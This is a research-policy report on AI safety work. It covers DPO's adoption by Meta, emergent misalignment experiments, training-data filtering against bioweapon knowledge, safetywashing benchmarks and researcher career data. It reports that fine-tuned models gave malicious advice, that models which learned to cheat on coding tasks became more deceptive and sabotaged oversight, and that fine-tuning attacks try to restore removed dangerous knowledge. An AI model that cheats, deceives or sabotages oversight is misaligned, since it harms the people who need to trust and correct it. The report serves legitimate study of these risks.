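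Safety researchers also face a risk that most other academics do not. They often try to make a model misbehave, and a company could treat this as a breach of its terms of use and close the account or take legal action. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a binding promise not to penalise people who test a model in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Credits and seats do not provide this protection unless the terms include it. Lavinda checked whether programmes made clear who was responsible for a group's use of a model, but not whether they protected people who attack it for research. A safe harbour would also cover only models that outsiders can already reach, so testing a model before its release would still require the developer's cooperation, for example through an embedded evaluator.

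## University and open-model experiments that reached industry

Research that is slow by frontier standards can still be useful if a company builds its result into a model. The best-documented example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that six Stanford researchers published in May 2023 and Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Two later results, on emergent misalignment and on filtering training data, interested companies or matched what they were already doing, but there is much less evidence that either changed a deployed model.

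### From Stanford to Llama 3

Developers improve chatbots partly by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Before direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard way to use these choices was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot, usually with an algorithm called PPO, so that its answers score well with the reward model without moving too far from the original chatbot's. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called this process complex and often unstable, since engineers have to train several models and keep generating new answers throughout.

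Rafailov and colleagues found that some algebra makes the separate reward model unnecessary. For any reward r, there is an exact formula for the chatbot that best balances a high reward against drift from the original:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the probability that the original chatbot gives that answer, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is very expensive to estimate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the formula for the reward gives

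$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the usual statistical model of human choice, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Engineers can then train the chatbot directly on the pairs by minimising the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

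where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the original chatbot gives the preferred answer 2% of the time and the rejected one 4% of the time. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½, or 0.69. Training then doubles the preferred answer's probability to 4% and cuts the rejected one's to a quarter of its original value, 1%, so the two logarithms differ by log 8, or 2.08. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.12 and this pair has little further influence on training. With β = 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.59, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart and the chatbot drifts further from the original.

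One weakness is that the loss can fall even when the chatbot becomes less likely to give the preferred answer. If the probability of the preferred answer fell from 2% to 1% and that of the rejected one from 4% to 0.25%, the logarithms would again differ by log 8, and the loss would be just as low.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. The first was writing positive film reviews, with a classifier supplying the true reward. For any amount of drift from the original model, DPO earned a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward. The second task was summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4, as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles,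 which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

The comparison was weaker on the third task, answering users' questions. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO-trained model from another source but found no settings at which it outperformed a base model without that training. They instead compared DPO with generating 128 answers and using a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well with far less computation.

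The project was academic, funded in part by a Stanford seed grant and a grant from the US Office of Naval Research, and a Stanford centre provided some of the computing. But it also depended on data from a company, Anthropic, which had released the 170,000 dialogues used for the third task.

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), came out fourteen months after the Stanford paper and describes six rounds of training after the main run, each with new human comparisons. Meta trained with DPO on the latest comparisons and discarded pairs whose answers annotators thought were similar. It also modified the method to stop the probability of preferred answers from falling, the weakness in the example above. Meta still kept a reward model, which it used to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 generated answers to a prompt as a training example.

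*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford experiments. A gap of fourteen months matters less for a training method than for a test of one particular model, because engineers can apply the method to whatever model they are building.

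### A safety method or a product method

DPO is clear evidence that companies use academic work, but people disagree about whether it is safety work. Rafailov and colleagues called control over a model's behaviour crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". Anthropic's dialogues were meant to teach a model to be harmless as well as helpful, and Meta describes its comparisons as data for "alignment".

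DPO is arguably a product method, because most of this training makes the chatbot more useful to customers. About 82% of Meta's comparisons were in a category called general English, which includes answering factual questions and following precise instructions. Another 7% were about coding. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument that the field has reduced human values to preferences about tasks such as summarising and completing code, so that "alignment" really means "business alignment".

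DPO trains a model to fit whatever preferences it is given. A chatbot will learn to refuse dangerous requests if annotators prefer refusals, and to flatter if they prefer flattery. DPO is therefore best seen as a general training tool whose effect on safety depends on the data. Meta's adoption of it shows that a university group can change how a company trains its models, but is weaker evidence that university safety research makes those models safer.

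The idea of training modern AI systems on human preferences came mainly from company researchers who had a safety motive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were concerned that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Three of the six researchers were at DeepMind, two were at OpenAI, and the sixth listed no affiliation. The team showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

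The agents received human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the game or simulator. One set of robot experiments used 700 comparisons, which take about 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although nobody knew how to write a suitable reward for that task.

Christiano and colleagues adapted the basic method of papers from 2012 and 2014 to much larger networks and harder tasks. Company researchers thus scaled up an existing idea, Stanford researchers simplified a later version of it, and Meta applied the simplified version to far larger models. Each sector's work was necessary to the result.

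### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o is a closed model, so the experiment was possible only because OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune it.

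*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with a control for intent, which separates the effect of insecure code from the effect of its apparent purpose. The control tests whether any fine-tuning on insecure code damages the model, whatever the code is for.

OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), in June 2025, within six months of the discovery. They reproduced the effect with code and then tried eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and used GPT-4o to write three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They judged the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to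 harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

In every subject, models became misaligned when trained on wrong answers but not when trained on correct ones. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly greater effect than obviously wrong ones, possibly because models trained on absurd advice gave more absurd replies, which the grading did not count as misaligned.

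Wang and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems, and afterwards became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. In another experiment, they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, yet misalignment still emerged. This suggested that the training was activating something the model had already learned.

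To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable concept. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models. They then artificially strengthened each one and kept the 10 with the most control over misalignment. The strongest represented what they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also completely suppressed the misalignment caused by the 6,000 insecure ones.

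The effect was weaker in more realistic conditions. When models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A developer would therefore be unlikely to turn an ordinary chatbot malicious just by training it on a few human mistakes.

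Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn then tested OpenAI's explanation on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents from an open training dataset for the likely source of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Outsiders cannot run that search for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

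*Emergent Misalignment Recruits* adds that researchers can find the relevant pattern in a model before anyone fine-tunes it to misbehave. This supports the idea that fine-tuning activates something already in the model.

An outside result can change a company's research programme within months, and the company's response can then lead to new university work. This influence on research is different from adoption. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed checking for misaligned features as an early warning when developers train new models, but their proposal does not show that OpenAI adopted the check.

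### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals. Many published defences for language models have failed when other researchers tested them more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

Three of the paper's ten authors worked at the nonprofit EleutherAI and seven at the UK AI Security Institute. Two of those seven were also at Oxford. The work was mainly non-academic, but universities with enough hardware could do similar experiments. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is small for a company but not for a typical academic group. Filtering the data alone took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, more than a quarter of the number that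 Princeton bought in 2024. The team relied on donated GPUs.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of terms common in biology research that could help someone make a weapon. More than 91% of documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small classifier could then decide which of the rest to remove. For the strongest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first stage. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

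The standard test of this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, well above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also created a harder version that never showed the model the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

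The team then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best earlier defences, but had no effect on the filtered models.

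Filtering has limits, though. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many for an attacker who already has the equipment. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP tests and their training texts cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

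It is hard to establish whether companies used the paper's findings. While the research was under way, several frontier developers announced that they had filtered harmful content from their own training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. They had started before the paper appeared, so the paper can't be the reason they started. It may have helped them filter better, but showing that would require evidence from inside the companies.

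### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Even when a company uses academic safety work, the work may not make its models safer. Ren and colleagues tested whether the scores researchers report as safety progress would have improved anyway as models became more capable. They combined the results of 26 chat models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

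| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
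| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, general capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and report the higher scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

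Benchmark creators have sometimes warned against this use. The BBQ test of social bias includes questions with enough context to determine the right answer, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions. Results on these clearer questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety. This counts as uptake of an academic benchmark, although the results provide little evidence about whether the model is biased.

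Because Ren and colleagues used only 26 models, their correlations can be off by around 20 percentage points by chance, so their 40% cut-off for a low correlation is approximate. A benchmark that mainly tracks capability across different models may still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this for one measure of how well models judge their own confidence, but say that researchers have often ignored such rules in later work. Ren and colleagues also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as interpretability, the most common topic among the conference papers counted earlier.

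By this measure, *Deep Ignorance* has a stronger claim to be safety research than DPO, though there is much better evidence of DPO's uptake. DPO was tested mainly on whether people or GPT-4 preferred its answers, which is close to what MT-Bench measures and tends to improve with capability anyway. *Deep Ignorance* aimed to remove knowledge that more capable models have more of, so scaling up would make the problem worse.

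### Whether safety research needs frontier models

DPO and *Deep Ignorance* both came from experiments on models well below the frontier. A 2026 analysis of 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 examined whether this is typical. It tested two hypotheses used to argue for and against building more capable AI.

One view is that safety research depends on progress in capability, because problems such as deception, and some of the methods for dealing with them, appear only in advanced models. Anthropic gave a version of this argument in 2023 as a major reason for its existence, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Another view is that safety can advance through theory and experiments on smaller models, while more capable models mostly add danger. Yudkowsky expressed a similar view in a 2023 article in TIME.

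The analyst used GPT-5.6 Sol to score the papers and posts from three annual reviews of technical safety research on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 meant the main result needed no AI model, and a 2 meant smaller or older models were enough. A 3 meant stronger models had improved the work, but the main result held without them. A 4 meant the work would have been impossible without frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol based its scores on the text, the publication date, the models used and the best model available at the time. It could score 477 of the 521 papers and posts.

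| Score | All scored work | Most cited quarter | With an author at a frontier company | Other known affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (frontier models not needed) | 64.4% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 (stronger models helped) | 32.9% | 47.9% | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| 4 (frontier models necessary) | 2.7% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.1% |

Researchers outside the frontier companies therefore had access to good enough models for most of the safety research in this collection. The more influential work relied more on stronger models, but very little of it strictly needed them. Frontier companies contributed to 36% of the work with known affiliations but 52% of the most cited. The difference could be due to their better access to models or, as with other citation counts, to their fame.

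The differences between topics were larger. All 43 pieces of theoretical work scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the work on interpretability. Of the work on evaluations, 62.5% scored 3. Control research had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9%, presumably because it is hard to use a weak model to test safeguards against a clever, uncooperative one.

Researchers may need access to a range of models more than they need the best one. Of the work whose models could be identified, 64% used both open and closed models and 26% used only open ones. Among the most cited work, 72% used both and 13% used only open models. An academic group with some GPUs and a budget for queries can use both, but one that can only afford open-weight models may have less influence.

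Some of the scores are doubtful, since the analyst checked only ten by hand and agreed with five. The other five differed by one point each, mostly over whether a stronger model had helped. The finding that 4s are rare is more reliable, because in a sample of 100, only 5% scored a 4 even under a version of the instructions written to favour the first hypothesis.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. The annual reviews don't cover everything, and they can't include unpublished research inside companies, where dependence on frontier models is probably highest. More than half of the scored work is from 2025. Researchers also tend to choose questions they can answer with the models they have. An academic who needs a closed model's internals won't write the paper, so a lack of access can make frontier models look unnecessary.

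The analysis also did not measure how long safety research takes to follow a new capability, although the first hypothesis predicts short delays and the second predicts long, variable ones. It recorded publication dates, which the audits of delay showed are a poor guide to when the experiments took place.

### Why success stories cannot give a rate of uptake

DPO shows that companies can adopt academic methods, but not how often they do. People remember DPO because Meta used it, and nobody compiles a list of the methods that companies ignored. The conference tracker lists 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026. Someone looking for three good examples could find them whether companies had used 1% of those papers (about 23) or 10% (about 233).

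The missing evidence can also make uptake look lower than it is. Meta published a detailed account of how it trained Llama 3, but other companies may use academic methods in closed models without saying so. A search of public documents would therefore give only a minimum estimate of uptake.

Even documented use of research doesn't establish how much difference the research made. Without the Stanford paper, Meta could have used PPO instead of DPO, and Llama 3 would probably still have learned from human preferences, but with more computing power. If O'Brien and colleagues had not published *Deep Ignorance*, some companies would still have filtered their training data.

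To estimate how often companies use such papers, researchers would need to draw papers at random before knowing whether they had been used, then look for each one in technical reports. They would probably need to ask company staff about the rest to rule out unpublished uses. If none of 300 randomly chosen papers had been used, researchers could apply the calculation used earlier for model failures and say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1%.

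## Career data on moves between universities and companies

The number of AI researchers at American universities roughly tripled between about 2000 and 2020, but the number working elsewhere grew more than sixfold. These counts come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 people. It found that 68% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2019, up from 48% in 2001.

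"Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education, so it includes nonprofits as well as companies such as Google. Like the other large career studies, it covers AI researchers in general. Data on safety researchers are much scarcer and come mostly from fellowship programmes.

### Who leaves

The pay gap is largest at the top. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay for the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. This gap grew fivefold for AI researchers and by 75% for scientists as a whole. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% in real terms, though Akcigit and colleagues think this is partly because their later data include more doctoral students and part-time teachers.

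In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. If that rate held, about 29% of the younger researchers would leave within five years. After 2017, younger researchers' moves to large, long-established firms increased, while their moves to smaller or newer employers stayed flat. About 70% of researchers who left academia for industry stayed there over the next five years.

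Some academics work in both sectors. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures are probably too low, since the employment data leave out most consulting.

New graduates have also moved toward industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, 26% were in tenure-track posts three years later and 5% were at one of six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft). For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%.

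### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also found that, three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents than they would have if their output had followed the comparison group's trend.

The large percentage rise in patents starts from a very low base. Before the move, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applying the percentage changes to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year after the move, which is about 1.4 fewer papers and a third of a patent more per researcher each year.

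The study compares researchers who joined companies with researchers who moved from one university to another. Comparing them with people who stayed in their jobs would mix the effect of joining a company with the effect of changing jobs, because moving house, setting up a new laboratory and learning a new employer's rules might reduce anyone's output for a while. The study also matched people by field, age and year, and the two groups' publication records had followed similar trends before they moved.

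But these researchers were not randomly assigned to their new jobs. Some may have joined companies because they had lost interest in writing papers, and they would have published less at a university too. Those who moved between universities were also publishing more before they moved, at 3.39 papers a year. Universities may have hired them because they were likely to keep publishing a lot, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the effect of joining a company. The result is good evidence that public output falls after a move to industry, but weaker evidence that the move causes all of the fall.

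The study also covers only moves between 2004 and 2018 by people who then spent at least four years in industry. It can't measure how much unpublished research these people did.

### A closer test of cause

Miserocchi and colleagues used conference decisions to study whether a publication makes a researcher more likely to join a large technology firm. The conference ICLR publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Its editors accept most papers with high ratings and reject most with low ones, but their decisions on papers in the middle are hard to predict. A 2014 experiment at NeurIPS found that a second review would have rejected 60% of the accepted papers. Two researchers with papers of similar quality can therefore get different decisions largely by luck.

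The study compared about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors differed from rejected ones in several ways, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones. After this weighting, the two groups had the same average age, education, publication record and job history, and their papers had the same typical rating. The main estimates exclude anyone who already worked at one of the six firms.

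Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of these firms by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years. Miserocchi and colleagues summarise the effect as 2 to 6 points. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), at 9.4 points in the third year, and was about 2 points for researchers already established in academia. Among students and postdocs, the increase lasted only for men, while acceptance made women more likely to get a tenure-track post.

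This comparison is stronger evidence of cause than one between people who chose different jobs, because the researchers did not choose whether ICLR accepted their papers. But it still relies on the adjustment capturing every important difference between accepted and rejected papers. After the adjustment, accepted papers still had average ratings 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, and recruiters may have noticed other qualities that the data don't record.

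The result means that a student's first research success also makes a company more likely to hire them away from the university. A safety group that trains its students well may therefore lose them sooner.

### The estimated loss of public papers

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six firms reduce published research by about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year. They base this estimate on a comparison of people who moved to these firms with people who took tenure-track jobs, not on the ICLR comparison. Five years later, those who moved to the firms were publishing about 57% less in total and 46% less in AI, relative to the tenure-track group.

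The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers who moved to companies had been increasing their output especially fast beforehand. If they did so to attract a job offer, some of the later fall in output would have happened anyway, and the estimate is too high. If they would have kept up that growth at a university, the estimate is too low.

Researchers who moved to the six firms wrote fewer papers overall but became more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth for citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which uses a different publication database, reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. The studies use different comparisons and measures of influence, so it isn't clear whether the best public work suffers from these moves.

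Safety made up 6.4% of papers at the ten conferences in *Whose Safety?* in 2025. If the same share of the 1,050 missing AI papers were about safety, about 67 safety papers would be missing each year. That is about 5% of the 1,282 safety papers those conferences accepted in 2025, so by this rough estimate, departures to the six firms would have slowed the field's growth only slightly.

Safety researchers may not follow the general pattern. Many leave universities for nonprofits, which often publish online, where neither career study would count their work. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and both studies mostly cover years before safety became a large field. Company safety teams also publish, though only with permission. Most importantly, a researcher who stops publishing may still be making deployed models safer. A count of papers would show a loss even if the researcher's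 ideas reached more users than they would have from a university.

### Where fellowship alumni go

MATS, the largest of the fellowship programmes, is the main source of career data on safety researchers. When advertising its summer 2026 programme, it claimed that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. In another announcement, MATS applied these percentages only to people who finished before 2025. Counting this way is fairer because the newest alumni have had little time to find jobs, but it makes the figures a poor guide to what happens straight after a fellowship.

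Only 123 people answered a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. MATS had trained 446 fellows by about the end of that year, so a little over a quarter of them replied, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do so. If 80% of the respondents, or 98 people, worked in safety, the share among all fellows could range from 22%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 94%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range much.

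The survey is also a poor guide to which sectors alumni work in. It lists 94% of respondents in the most recent group as working at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company. Some jobs could count as both, but the 100% figure is hard to believe because MATS reports in its own summary that, in most groups, 50% to 80% or more worked at safety nonprofits or safety companies.

MATS reviewed a 2024 group that stayed for an extension after the main programme and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. Many people counted as working in the field soon after a fellowship may therefore depend on short grants, and a good number go back to universities.

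An outside check modestly supports the 80% figure. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowship programmes, including MATS. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. About 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies but not on teams explicitly devoted to safety. Clay had no formal definition of safety work and described the results as directional. The sample also leaves out people who never listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field might be less likely to list it.

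None of these figures measures how many people entered the field because of a fellowship. Some fellows would have found safety jobs anyway, especially since the programmes select applicants who are already committed. As with doctorates, comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to estimate the effect.

### What employers lack

Organisations are short of people who can supervise others, according to 23 interviews that MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many promising juniors apply, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. Employers therefore prefer people who can already set their own direction and work with little help. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount held back hiring.

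The most valuable and elusive skill was research taste, which means knowing which questions are promising, how large a project should be and when to drop it. Employers also wanted people who could navigate a large existing codebase and coordinate with other teams. For policy jobs, the main gap was direct experience of how government works.

Frontier companies distinguish between researchers who explore new safety methods and engineers who build those methods into products. The engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The interviewees thought that people could learn this job only inside a frontier company, and companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers. A university can train someone to discover a safety method, but can't easily train them to build it into a product.

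AI coding tools may worsen the shortage of senior people. Experienced engineers can recognise badly designed code and tell an AI agent how to improve it, while juniors often accept whatever the agent produces. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they hire fewer juniors, it is unclear where the next generation of supervisors will get their experience.

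These interviews collected impressions and were not a representative survey, and MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs more training. But the findings fit Gleave's argument that universities are useful mainly for training research leads. Several employers said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently. They also trusted recommendations from safety researchers they knew, but gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors tend to praise all their students.

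### Careers in both directions

In some of the best-known moves from universities to companies, researchers brought others with them or kept a partial tie to their university. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up from his University of Toronto laboratory to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time academic work at New York University to become the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory. Akcigit and colleagues also mention Douglas Hanley, an economist and former student of one of them, who gave up a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI start-up.

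Hinton left Google in 2023. Paul Christiano moved from OpenAI to ARC and then to the US government's AI testing centre, and by late 2026 he had roles at all three. Jacob Hilton also moved from OpenAI to ARC.

Some researchers who leave one company join another. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI systems more capable than people, now co-leads a similar team at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, whose departure from Google DeepMind Bagchi cited in his case for universities, was at Anthropic by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. The interview also mentions two former MATS fellows at nonprofits they helped found, Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland at Timaeus.

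These people are prominent, so their careers can't show how common each route is. They do show that researchers move in both directions and that a single move doesn't always predict where someone ends up. Carlini and Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also mentor MATS fellows, so some company researchers still train newcomers who don't work for them.

### What one departure costs

Suppose a safety professor leaves for a company in 2027. The professor had been supervising five doctoral students at a time for five years each, so one graduated every year. The current students finish with other supervisors, but the university does not replace the professor. The next student would have started in 2028 and graduated in 2033, so the departure means one fewer graduate each year from 2033, or five fewer by 2037.

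At the company, the professor mentors fellows once a year. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, or 1.2 per mentor. If a fraction *s* of the fellows become safety researchers because of this mentoring, the net number of researchers forgone after *H* years is

$$L = (H-5) - 1.2\,s\,H \qquad (H \ge 5)$$

This assumes that every doctoral student would have become a safety researcher and that none of them could have done so with another supervisor.

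| By the end of | Doctoral graduates forgone | Fellows mentored | Value of *s* at which mentoring makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 2037 | 5 | 12 | 42% |
| 2042 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| 2047 | 15 | 24 | 63% |

If *s* is 20%, the field has 2.6 fewer researchers in 2037 than it would have had, and if *s* is 80%, it has 4.6 more. MATS says 80% of its alumni work in safety, but that figure doesn't measure *s* because it includes people who would have entered the field without a fellowship. Similarly, the example overstates the loss from the professor's departure if some of the missing students would have found another supervisor.

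Whether the university replaces the professor affects the result more than most of the other assumptions do. If it hired another safety researcher after missing only two years of admissions, it would lose two graduates in total, and mentoring would make up for them by 2037 if *s* were 17%. But the department might hire someone in a different field, and the professor might be too busy at the company to mentor anyone. Krueger's guesses about how many researchers each sector trains imply a much larger loss, of seven every five years.

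The example also treats a fellow and a doctoral graduate as equals, although they get very different amounts of supervision. MATS fellows spend one to two hours a week with their mentor, so the ten-week autumn 2026 programme gives them 10 to 20 hours. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 hours over five years. If supervision time were all that mattered, 12 fellows would be worth only about one doctoral graduate by 2037, and the company's mentoring would replace at most a fifth of the loss. Many fellows already have research experience, though, so they may need less help. Some later start a doctorate, and they need professors who are still at universities to supervise them.

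## Interviews, funding records and the choice of research topics

A newcomer to AI safety research usually starts with a problem that a mentor suggested, depends on a funder who liked the proposal, and hopes the work will lead to a job. Company researchers also need permission to publish their findings. Mentors, funders and employers can all steer the field towards some questions and away from others. Most of the evidence that they do comes from interviews and personal accounts, which can show that this happens but not how often.

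### Mentors

The best interviews on this subject come from *Studying People to Study AI*, which Jessica Bo and colleagues at the University of Toronto and McGill published in August 2026. They wanted to know why AI safety and ethics researchers so rarely run studies on people, such as experiments on how a chatbot affects its users. They surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Among those surveyed, 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophical questions. About 71% of those surveyed were in academia.

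Respondents from every discipline wanted to do more research on people than they did, but they disagreed about how useful it was. Bo and colleagues asked them to compare methods that involve people, such as trying out a fix with users, with methods that don't, such as an automated benchmark. For serious risks that already exist, researchers in the social group rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others, and technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. If the estimated effects simply add up, technical researchers would slightly prefer methods that don't involve people for smaller, more distant risks.

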